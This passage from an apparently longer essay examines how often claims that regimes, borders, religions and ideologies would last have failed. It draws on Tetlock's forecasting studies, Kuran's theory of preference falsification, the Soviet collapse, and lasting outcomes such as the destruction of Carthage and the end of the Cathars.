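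In the same article, Kirkpatrick judged that the Sandinistas, the Marxist rebels who had just taken over Nicaragua, were skilful at consolidating power and that Ayatollah Khomeini was inept at it. The Sandinistas lost power in the 1990 election but won it back in 2006. Khomeini ruled Iran until he died in 1989, and the Islamic Republic survived him.

### Religion and liberal democracy

Some forecasts of permanence concern ideas, and these are harder to check than forecasts about governments. In 1968 the sociologist Peter Berger, treating secularisation as irreversible, told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century religious believers were likely to survive only in "small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". Because he gave a date, readers could check his forecast, and by 2000 it was clearly wrong. He had already said so in *The Desecularization of the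 World* (1999), where he called the world "as furiously religious as it ever was", apart from western Europe and an educated international elite.

Berger's 1999 retraction has held up better than his 1968 forecast of religious decline. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that about 76 per cent of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, down from about 77 per cent in 2010. Some two thirds of the rest live in China, where many people who claim no religion still burn incense or visit temples. But Berger's later view has not held everywhere. He treated the United States as a religious country, in contrast to western Europe, yet Pew found that the share of American adults calling themselves Christian fell from 78 per cent in 2007 to 62 per cent in 2023–24. Berger made his forecast when churches were emptying and retracted it after twenty years of religious revival in the Middle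 East, Africa and Latin America. Both judgements followed the trend of the time, a tendency Orwell had described.

Francis Fukuyama's essay *The End of History?* appeared in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall opened. Fukuyama, then a US State Department official, suggested that the world might be reaching "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". His claim was narrower than the one his critics usually attack. He thought that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas, and he expected nationalist violence and terrorism to continue. He did not say that events would stop or that every country would soon be a democracy. He ended by wondering whether the boredom of such a world might start history again.

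Fukuyama's claim was about ideology, so wars and coups since 1989 are poor evidence against it. A rival ideology with appeal across many cultures would be much better evidence. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, but most of those autocracies hold multiparty elections and their rulers usually claim to be democrats, which is roughly what one would expect if they had no rival ideal to offer. China's government does offer one, though few foreign movements have taken it up as movements across the world once took up Soviet communism. Because Fukuyama gave no date, later events could disprove his claim, but there is no point at which it could be confirmed.

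In a 1996 article with two colleagues, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi called democracies with incomes above $6,000 per person "impregnable" and said that they could "be expected to live forever". In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Przeworski and Limongi followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and found that no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, which was $6,055 in 1985 prices. Thirty-two democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that level, while 39 of the 69 democracies below it had fallen.

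The problem is the same as with Kirkpatrick's clean record. If rich democracies had faced a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, there would still have been nearly a one-in-four chance of 736 years without a breakdown. Some have since broken down. The Thai army overthrew an elected government in 2014, when Thailand was a little above the threshold on most ways of converting the figures. Turkey and Hungary were well above it when V-Dem stopped classing them as democracies in the 2010s. Whether those two count as breakdowns depends on the definition of democracy, because Przeworski calls a country democratic if the government can lose an election and leave, and both countries kept holding elections that an opposition could contest.

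If we count all three breakdowns, over the perhaps 2,000 years that rich democracies have now accumulated between them, the yearly risk is about 0.15 per cent. This is a third of the risk for Arbesman's empires and implies an average life of more than 600 years. Przeworski and Limongi were right that wealth goes with durable democracy, though "forever" overstated a good result. Unlike most politicians who promise permanence, they had found a reason to expect it.

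### Collapses that came late or not at all

Forecasters have also expected collapse too soon. In 1969 Andrei Amalrik, a Russian historian and dissident, wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which was published in the West in 1970. He expected the country to collapse between 1980 and 1985, during a long war with China, as its non-Russian peoples broke away, beginning in the Baltic region, the Caucasus and Ukraine.

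The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, six years after the end of Amalrik's range, along the national lines he had described. The war with China he predicted never came. He forecast the outcome far better than almost any Western specialist of his time, but he was wrong about the date and only half right about the cause. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd did better on timing in *La chute finale* (1976), where he gave the Soviet system ten to thirty years, partly because its infant mortality had started to rise. But many people forecast a Soviet collapse between 1917 and 1991, and some were bound to come close, as the Roman augur Vettius did with his vultures.

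Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China for many years, predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) that the People's Republic would last "five years, perhaps ten". He pointed to state banks full of bad loans and to state companies that would struggle against foreign competitors once China joined the World Trade Organization. The bad loans were real, but the government moved them to special companies and put new capital into the banks, and exports grew very fast. At the end of 2011 Chang admitted that he had been wrong, but only by a year, and told readers to bet on 2012. The Communist Party is still in power 25 years after the book was published.

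Chang's failed prediction is weaker evidence of China's stability than it appears. If the regime had faced a 5 per cent risk of collapse every year, which is very high for an established state, it would still have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving the ten years and a 28 per cent chance of surviving 25. Chang was wrong to be sure that a serious weakness would soon be fatal. People have made the same mistake about other orders that lasted.

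### Tetlock's experts

These forecasters are all famous, so their record may not be typical. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided that problem by asking experts questions and recording every answer. Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and over almost twenty years he collected 82,361 forecasts from them. Jason Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's 2005 book about the results. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

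According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book that Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15 per cent of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Somebody who says that nobody can undo an order is rating its end as impossible, so the 15 per cent figure is a reason to be cautious about such claims, though it is not an estimate of how often they fail. Many of the questions were about elections or economic growth, and they were settled within one to five years, whereas a claim of permanence has no end date and so has more time to prove wrong.

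*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the older project. Experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a simple rule that assumed leaders, policies and economies would change as often as they had in the past. Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular version of this finding, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

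Experts' politics shaped what they expected of the Soviet Union but had little effect on their accuracy. Tetlock recalls in *Superforecasting* that when he began his research in the early 1980s, conservatives expected the Soviet system to keep producing hard-line leaders, while liberals feared that Reagan's confrontational policy would strengthen the hardliners in Moscow. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985 and began to loosen the system. Conservatives then said that Reagan had forced the change, and liberals said that the failing Soviet economy had made it unavoidable, though neither side had used its explanation to forecast the change.

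In the larger project, too, whether forecasters were on the left or right made little difference to their accuracy. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big idea, and Burnham would have been in the second group. Experts whose forecasts were wrong often said they had been nearly right, or right but early, as Chang did in 2011.

### Borders over twenty-five years

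The 2023 paper bears more directly on permanence because it covers long-range forecasts of things that seldom change. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 people to forecast 40 borders and possible secessions, giving the likelihood that each border would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues could score the answers in 2022. Nine of the 40, or 23 per cent, changed within 25 years. For example, Sudan split in two, and Russia took territory from Georgia and Ukraine.

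For the borders that changed, the nine specialists in border disputes and secession had put the chance of change at 37 per cent on average, and the other forecasters at 41 per cent. For the borders that did not change, both groups had said 14 per cent. So they could tell shaky borders from firm ones to some extent, but they thought the typical change that occurred was less likely than not.

Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 30 per cent forecast for an event that occurred would score (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over 25 years the forecasters scored 0.15. Someone who had declared all 40 borders permanent would have scored 0.23. Someone who knew in advance that 23 per cent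 of the borders would change, and gave that probability for each one, would have scored 0.17, slightly worse than the forecasters.

Tetlock's specialists in border disputes had no advantage over the others. Specialists did better at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, scoring 0.05 against 0.08 over 25 years, where lower is better. Orwell had guessed, without any data, that educated people in England in 1940 were more likely than the rest to expect a German victory. Tetlock's border specialists did not do as badly as that, but expertise in a subject evidently does not always improve judgement of what will last in it.

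The study was small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10 per cent, so they had to round very small chances to either zero or 10. As a result, 65 per cent of answers were zero. Tetlock and his colleagues had also picked countries where trouble seemed plausible, so 23 per cent is far too high a rate for borders in general. To check whether luck had decided the scores, they recalculated them as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, in turn, and the scores got only slightly worse.

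The forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. At a constant risk, an event with a 20 per cent chance in five years has a 67 per cent chance in 25. Most forecasters who gave a border at least a 10 per cent chance of changing in five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. Tetlock and colleagues think these forecasters anchored on their first estimate. A risk that fell over time would have justified the smaller increases, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that explanation for 1997 to 2022. Someone who anchors like this can be right about the next five years and still greatly overestimate how long an order will last.

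### How the time horizon decides who looks right

How hard it is to predict that something will last depends almost entirely on how far ahead the forecast reaches. A political order with a constant 0.5 per cent risk of ending each year, a little above the figure for Arbesman's empires, has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 61 per cent chance of surviving a century.

| Forecast | Chance that it is right |
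|---|---|
| "Still here next year" | 99.5 per cent |
| "Still here in 25 years" | 88 per cent |
| "Still here in 100 years" | 61 per cent |
| "Still here in 500 years" | 8 per cent |
| "Still here in 1,000 years" | 0.7 per cent |

People who forecast only that an order will survive another year will have an excellent record, even if they understand little about it. Suppose an observer had predicted at the start of every year from 1923 that the Soviet Union would still exist at the end of it. The observer would have been right 68 times before being wrong in 1991. A rival who forecast collapse every year would have been right only in 1991, but would have become famous for it. Neither record would show whether the forecaster could judge how long the country would last.

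A good record of predictions over short periods therefore doesn't justify claims about centuries. Most of what people learn about durability in a lifetime comes from the short periods in the top two rows of the table, where "it will last" is nearly always correct. They then make the same prediction about the longer periods in the bottom rows. Burnham's habit of projecting the present forward would have worked well in a quiet decade.

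An expert in 1985 who put the chance of a Soviet collapse by 1991 at 3 per cent may have reasoned well and been unlucky, because an order with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent has only about a 3 per cent chance of ending within six years. It takes many forecasts to find out whether events people call nearly impossible happen 3 per cent of the time or 15, so Tetlock's thousands of answers are better evidence about human judgement than the most famous mistakes.

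### The statements side by side

The eleven statements in the table are not a random sample. Most are included because they failed memorably or came true against expectation, and a few because their authors were influential or gave a date.

| Who and when | Kind | What they said | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham, 1941 | Forecast | Germany's conquest of Europe is "irreversible" | The Allies undid it by 1945 | False permanence |
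| Orwell, 1946 | Forecast | Capitalism is "obviously doomed" | It still exists, and Russia went back to it | Missed permanence |
| Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1956 | Forecast | Internal revolution is unlikely outside the satellites | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a popular revolution | Right as worded |
| Berger, 1968 | Forecast | Only small sects of believers by the twenty-first century | About 76 per cent of people identified with a religion in 2020 | Missed permanence |
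| Amalrik, 1970 | Forecast | The Soviet Union will collapse between 1980 and 1985 | It broke up in 1991 | Right, but early |
| Smith, 1976 | Boast | No black majority rule, "not in a thousand years" | He accepted it in principle after six months | False permanence |
| Kirkpatrick, 1979 | Forecast | No grounds to expect communist regimes to transform themselves | Several did from 1989; China, Cuba and North Korea remain one-party states | False permanence in part |
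| Honecker, January 1989 | Boast | The Berlin Wall will stand in 100 years if the reasons for it persist | It opened after 294 days | False permanence |
| Fukuyama, 1989 | Forecast | Liberal democracy may be the final form of government | No rival has comparable worldwide appeal, but autocracies are numerous | Nobody can score it yet |
| Przeworski and Limongi, 1996–97 | Forecast | Democracies above about $6,000 a head can be expected to last forever | Thailand's fell in 2014, and arguably Turkey's and Hungary's | Right about durability, wrong about "forever" |
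| Chang, 2001 | Forecast | The People's Republic will fall within ten years | The Communist Party still governs | Missed permanence so far |

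## Why entrenched orders came apart

Chang was right about China's bad loans and Amalrik about the Soviet Union's restless republics, but neither could tell whether or when those weaknesses would bring down the state. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues sort the forces that have ended governments into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and social change, and rebellion from within. They admit the list is incomplete and its items overlap.

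The best evidence on how much each force has mattered concerns dictators since 1945. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means. Government insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally. Regimes also often outlast their rulers, and only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime as well. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown*, traced 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

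### Foreign armies and richer neighbours

Foreign conquest used to end orders far more often than it does now. It ended the Third Reich and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies took its capital. Fazal found that violent state deaths became rare after 1945, and foreign intervention removed only 16 of the leaders in Svolik's count, or 5 per cent.

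A foreign power can also upset an order without invading. Japan's shoguns had kept the country largely closed since the 1630s and had almost completely suppressed the use of guns. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, their government, which had lasted 250 years, began to rearm in a hurry. Lords who had bought their own Western weapons overthrew it in 1868.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks foreign examples did similar damage to communism. He argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-communist societies were obviously richer and happier. This is plausible but hard to measure, and one good test points against it. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal barely reached the valley around Dresden. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared surveys from the late 1980s and found that East Germans with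 Western television were, if anything, more satisfied with the regime than those without it. They suggest that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. Caplan could reply that his argument concerns officials, who saw the West at first hand and had to run the country.

### When leaders die

Caplan's larger claim is that succession threatens totalitarian regimes. On the economics website Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck, and answers that they face a dilemma. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones falls dangerously behind unless it lets its future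 leaders see how others live, but what they see demoralises them before they take power. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks that such regimes have ended either in this way or through defeat in war.

The dates support Caplan's claim about succession better than his explanation of it. Within a month of Stalin's death, his heirs ordered the release of more than a million prisoners, and Nikita Khrushchev had barely been outside the communist world when he denounced Stalin in 1956. Stalin's heirs had a simpler motive, since he had killed many of their colleagues and none of them wanted to live under another Stalin. Deng fits Caplan's explanation more closely, because he had worked in France as a young man and toured Japan, Singapore and the United States in the months around the start of his reforms.

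North Korea does not fit the pattern at all, because the Kim family passed on power in 1994 and 2011 without loosening its rule in this way. A contributor to *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, an online discussion that Caplan hosted, suggested that dictators who fight their way to the top get rid of anyone almost as ruthless as themselves, so their successors are milder, whereas a ruling family can pick an equally brutal heir. Another participant doubted that families are good at choosing such heirs.

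New leaders can also tighten a regime. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes a brief period in the 1980s when real political reform seemed possible in China, and argues that the country is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarian rule. If he is right, changes of leader have both loosened and tightened the regime under the same party.

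In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, described fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders to estimate how factors such as age change a leader's yearly risk of losing power. The model estimated that authoritarian rulers who did not age would last four years longer on average, on top of about twelve. A new dictator's risk of losing power is high, falls as he disposes of rivals, stays low for a while and then climbs slowly, and ageing explains only part of the climb. Few dictators die of natural causes. Most are brought down by other dangerous people around them, as Svolik's count also suggests.

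Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent, which implies a yearly risk of losing power of only 0.34 per cent from 1953 to 2018. An average reign of sixteen years implies a yearly risk of roughly one in sixteen, which would have given Stalin a chance of under 2 per cent. But he was far more secure than the average dictator, and a yearly risk of 2 per cent would have given him a 27 per cent chance. Sandberg's average gain of four years could also come from a few extreme cases, for example if 2 per cent of dictators gained 200 years each from not ageing and the rest gained nothing.

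Sandberg and Caplan are partly answering different questions, since Sandberg estimates how long a ruler keeps office and Caplan is interested in what the next ruler does with it. Research on rulers who died in office supports this distinction. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, argue that most changes of leader give a regime's opponents an opening but that a death in office does not. According to the press release *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), they examined all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. Even in personalist dictatorships, where one person dominates the party and the army, about 80 per cent of regimes survive the leader's death, according to the Meduza interview *A very grim portrait* (2023).

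Part of the gap between 87 and 43 per cent arises because rulers who died in office had already secured their regimes. They had held power for 16 years on average, against seven for the rest, according to the study's summary for Good Authority. The other exits include coups and revolutions, many of which aim to end the regime. The test also covers only a year, so Stalin's and Mao's deaths both count as stable, although the policies that most defined their rule were gone within a few years. Deaths in office may become more common, since Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

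Rulers have tried to solve the problem with rules of inheritance. Most modern autocrats avoid naming a successor, because a named successor can gather supporters and seize power early. Without one, the elite has little reason to stay loyal to an ageing ruler who will soon be unable to reward it. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, gives the elite an heir who is usually young enough to wait. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs were deposed in states with primogeniture, and by 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted the rule or fallen to foreign enemies.

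Primogeniture secured the succession more reliably than it preserved a king's policies. Henry VIII's three children ruled England one after another, and the official religion changed under each of them.

### New technology and social change

Technology and social change work more slowly, and their effects are harder to isolate. Finnveden and colleagues cite farming, which led large groups to live close together, favouring hierarchy and probably making people more willing to accept it, and the printing press, which helped spread Protestantism. The economist Jared Rubin, whom they cite on the press, found that towns with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Since rich or restless towns might have attracted both printers and Protestants, he used each town's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to estimate the effect of the press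 itself.

The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* similarly attributes much of the Soviet collapse to social changes like those in countries that had never been totalitarian, and blames specialists for failing to notice them. About 18 per cent of Soviet citizens lived in towns in 1926. By 1989 about 66 per cent did, and many more had been to university.

China has since gone through much the same change without the same result. The share of its people living in towns and cities rose from about a quarter in 1990 to two thirds in 2024, and the Communist Party is still in power. Such social change may make an order easier to overturn, but it is a poor guide to whether or when that will happen.

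### Hidden opposition

A ruler's supporters seldom desert because of a single failure. Torigian (2023) recalls in *A Hard Act to Follow* that some observers speculated in 2022 that the bungled invasion of Ukraine would bring Putin down, but he was still in office a year later. When support does collapse, it can collapse very fast, and Kuran (1989) set out a theory of why in *Sparks and prairie fires*.

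The economist Timur Kuran observes that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before that person will too. Fear of punishment raises the threshold, and disgust at having to pretend lowers it.

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in eastern Europe, uses the example of a country of ten people with the thresholds in the first row below.

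| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before (per cent) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold after (per cent) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In a society of ten people, person 1 opposes the government regardless of what others do, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. Persons 2 and 3 will join only when it reaches 20 per cent, so it doesn't grow. Then a small event, perhaps an insult from an official, lowers person 2's threshold to 10 per cent. Person 2 joins, which brings opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for person 3, whose joining is enough for person 4, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. Only person 10, whose threshold is 100 per cent, stays at home.

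Nobody watching from outside could have seen the change coming, because the country had only one open dissenter until person 2 joined. The result also depends on the other thresholds in the row. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same insult would have produced only two dissenters.

The average level of discontent does not determine whether a group revolts either. Ten people with thresholds of 10 each would never start, because nobody would go first, even though their average threshold is far lower than the 46 of the group that revolted.

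A revolution of this kind should surprise the people who take part in it, and survey evidence suggests that East Germany's did. Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Five per cent said they had, 18 per cent said they had but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. People tend to exaggerate their foresight afterwards, so the true share who expected it was probably lower.

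West Germans were not much better at foreseeing reunification. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reproduces polls asking whether they expected the division of Germany to end in the foreseeable future. In 1953, 43 per cent thought it certain or probable. That share had fallen to 7 per cent by 1983, then rose to 23 per cent in 1989 as reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union raised hopes.

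Kuran acknowledged that nobody can observe the thresholds in his theory beforehand, so it can explain almost any sudden revolution afterwards but predict almost none. The theory must also explain why such cascades are rare. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to look for the conditions that make them more or less likely.

Hidden opposition is not enough by itself either. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, notes that 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt in June 1953, which Soviet tanks put down. There were no more mass demonstrations until 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, with more than 300,000 turning out on 6 November. East Germans may well have hated their government as much in 1953. But in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and more people joined the marches once they saw that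 nobody was shooting.

### The Soviet collapse

All of these causes were present in the Soviet Union between 1985 and 1991, in peacetime. Aron, in *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, warns against treating its end as the obvious result of economic failure. In 1985 the country had much the same natural and human resources as ten years earlier. Soviet citizens queued for food and lived less well than most eastern Europeans, but the state had survived far greater hardship without loosening its control.

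The Soviet Union was under heavy foreign pressure but was far from defeated. It was spending a very large share of its income on arms, it had been fighting in Afghanistan since 1979, and the price of oil, its main export, fell by about half in 1986.

Three Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, also died in office within 28 months. In March 1985 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Each death would count as stable in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, because the regime was intact a year later. Yet Chernenko's death mattered a great deal because it brought Gorbachev to power. Gorbachev had travelled in Italy, France and Canada, and his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador in Ottawa. They are a strong example of the successors Caplan describes, whom the outside world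 had unsettled.

Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed partly free elections. In the early summer of 1989 millions of people watched live broadcasts of the new parliament, in which deputies criticised the party and the secret police. In Kuran's terms, viewers were learning how many others thought as they did. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, found that partly open regimes lasted five years on average between 1946 and 2008, compared with more than ten for both autocracies and democracies. But some regimes may open up because they are already failing, so openness need not be what shortens their lives.

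In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, which encouraged independence movements in the Soviet republics. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991, but Gorbachev did not order a general crackdown. In a referendum that March, 76 per cent of voters chose to keep a reformed union, although six republics, including the three Baltic ones, refused to hold the vote.

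Cohen argues in *Soviet Fates and Lost Alternatives* that the Soviet Union could have reformed and that its break-up was avoidable. The referendum is some evidence for this view, but not strong evidence, because Kuran's theory gives a reason to distrust what people say in public about a government that still looks powerful.

The Soviet regime's own supporters brought about its final collapse. In August 1991 the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But officers would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was holding out, and the coup failed in three days. Leaders in the other republics, most of them lifelong communists, then recast themselves as nationalists. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev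 resigned on 25 December.

Chirot, in *What happened in Eastern Europe*, doubts that anyone can fully explain such events by taking economic, political, cultural and social causes separately, because they were all connected. That is fair, but we can rank some of the causes by their timing. The richer West, the educated townspeople and the private contempt for the party were all present in 1975, so they help to explain why a collapse was possible but not why it came when it did. The change of leader explains the timing better.

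China shows that a regime can survive even a reforming leader and mass protest. In June 1989 Deng ordered the army to clear the demonstrators from Beijing. The army killed many people, and the party stayed in power. Gorbachev was unwilling to use force on that scale, and by the time the coup plotters tried in 1991, they could not rely on their soldiers. An army's willingness to shoot depends partly on whether its officers still believe in the regime. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, likewise treat coercion, legitimacy and foreign influence as things to study together.

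### What lets the old order return

These causes explain why an order ends. Whether the previous order returns depends on whether a carrier has kept it available. Carriers include texts, exiles, surviving institutions, foreign recognition and people who remember the old order. The Jesuits in Russia were carriers of the Society of Jesus, and the exiles in Paris were carriers of the Polish state.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had unusually good foundations for restoring their independence. On 23 July 1940, during the Soviet takeover, the American diplomat Sumner Welles declared that the United States would not recognise it. The United States had already frozen the three countries' assets, which later helped fund their diplomats' work in America for half a century. Estonian exiles formed a government in Oslo in 1953, and its last head handed over his credentials to Estonia's new president,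 Lennart Meri, in October 1992. Latvia restored its 1922 constitution. In August 1989, perhaps two million people joined hands across the three republics to mark fifty years since the pact in which Hitler and Stalin had divided up the region.

Other Soviet republics became independent without such help, including some in Central Asia that had never been states within those borders, so foreign recognition was not necessary for independence. But it affected how soon the Baltic states became independent and what kind of independence they got. Moscow recognised them on 6 September 1991, more than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and they could claim to be restoring old states, with their citizens and laws, instead of founding new ones.

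The survival of people who keep an overthrown order's claim alive is not enough to restore it. The Romanov family survived in exile, and its head visited St Petersburg in November 1991, but after 74 years very few Russians remembered the monarchy and almost nobody with power wanted it back.

Carriers wear out, which gives a rough way to think about the chance of a reversal. Suppose an order has a constant yearly risk *h* of ending, and the last carrier of what it displaced has a constant yearly risk *k* of disappearing. If the old order returns whenever a carrier is still there at the end, the chance of a reversal is

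h / (h + k)

Using Arbesman's 0.45 per cent for *h*, the chance is 26 per cent if the carrier lasts 80 years on average, about as long as living memory, and 64 per cent if it lasts 400 years on average, as a written scripture or a church might. Both figures are too high to the extent that some carriers, like the Romanovs, survive without anyone wanting what they carry.

The formula also treats the two risks as independent, but rulers who want their order to last often attack the people who keep the old one alive. Stalin deported roughly 200,000 people from the Baltic states, about 90,000 of them in March 1949, and settlers arrived from the rest of the Soviet Union. Between the mid-1930s and 1989, Estonians fell from 88 to about 62 per cent of Estonia's population, and Latvians from about three quarters to 52 per cent of Latvia's. Some people who remembered independence still outlived Soviet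 rule, since someone who was 20 when the Soviet army arrived in 1940 was 71 when it lost control.

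## Outcomes that were never undone

Many outcomes have lasted for centuries. If a displaced order can return only while a carrier survives, its loss should be permanent once the last carrier is gone. An outcome should also last if going back would be too burdensome for nearly everyone, even if people remember the alternative. We can test both ideas against well-known cases, but these can't show how common lasting outcomes are, because people remember them for having lasted.

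### Destroyed states and peoples

Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC after a three-year siege, sold perhaps 50,000 survivors into slavery and forbade anyone to live on the site. The historian Polybius, who was there, reported that the Roman commander, Scipio Aemilianus, wept and quoted Homer on the fall of Troy because he feared the same fate for Rome. Scipio seems to have thought the end of Carthage was final, and the Carthaginian state never returned. The ban on living there did not last, and in about 29 BC Augustus founded a Roman city on the site that became one of the largest in the empire.

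Country people near Carthage still spoke Punic, the Carthaginians' language, in Augustine's time, more than 500 years after the siege. But the government and ruling families were gone, and the peasants who still spoke Punic had no obvious reason to want them back.

The Cathars fit the carrier explanation better. They were a Christian sect, strongest in southern France, that the Church condemned as heretical. MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209 to 1229 achieved its goal partly by killing about 200,000 Cathars. If that many people died, a large share must have been Catholics. At Béziers in 1209, the bishop had a list of about 220 suspected heretics, but the pope's legate reported nearly 20,000 dead.

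Many Cathars were still alive when the crusade ended, and inquisitors hunted them for another century. A Cathar joined the sect's spiritual elite through a rite that only its existing members could perform. Once the last of them died, nobody could validly admit another, even with the text of the rite. In 1321 the authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known member of this elite in Languedoc. A manual that the inquisitor Bernard Gui finished two or three years later still taught his colleagues how to question Cathars, so contemporaries seem not to have realised how close the sect was to its end.

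The population collapse in the Americas after 1492 was far larger. Estimates of the 1492 population range from under 10 million to over 100 million, and many historians think it fell by 80 to 90 per cent within about 150 years. Diseases new to the Americas, such as smallpox and measles, caused most of the deaths, and war and forced labour also killed many people. The Spanish friar Domingo de Betanzos predicted that the indigenous peoples of Mexico would die out. Their numbers began to recover in the seventeenth century, and tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today.

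Some states, such as the Inca empire, never returned even though many people kept their language or memory alive. About 8 million people still speak Quechua, the empire's main language. In 1780 José Gabriel Condorcanqui, who claimed descent from the last Inca ruler, took the name Túpac Amaru II and led a huge uprising in Peru. The Spanish executed him and banned Inca dress and plays about the Incas. In 1816 Manuel Belgrano, a leader of Argentina's independence movement, proposed an Inca king for the new country, but the congress did not adopt the idea. Supporters of an Inca restoration lacked the soldiers or the votes to achieve it.

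### Conversions

The emperor Constantine began to favour Christianity in 312, and his nephew Julian tried to restore the old gods when he came to power in 361. Most of Julian's subjects were probably still pagan, and many temples and priests remained. But he died on campaign in Persia after 20 months, and his successors were Christians. His restoration, like Mary I's in England, depended on one short reign, so it is hard to know whether it would have succeeded if he had ruled longer.

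In 423 a law of Theodosius II set rules for any remaining pagans while asserting that there were none. There were still pagans more than a century later, when John of Ephesus claimed to have converted some 70,000 in Asia Minor. But paganism continued to decline, and no European state has gone back to the old gods. In recent decades many Europeans have left Christianity, mostly for no religion. An Icelandic association revived the worship of the Norse gods in 1972, but it has only a few thousand members.

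Arab armies conquered Egypt and the rest of North Africa between 639 and about 709. Some Christians under Arab rule expected it to be brief. A widely copied Syriac text from about 690, falsely attributed to the bishop Methodius, predicted that it would last seventy years and that a Roman emperor would soon end it. Conversion to Islam took centuries. More than 500 bishops had attended a council at Carthage in 411, but by 1076 Pope Gregory VII complained that Africa no longer had the three bishops needed to consecrate a new one.

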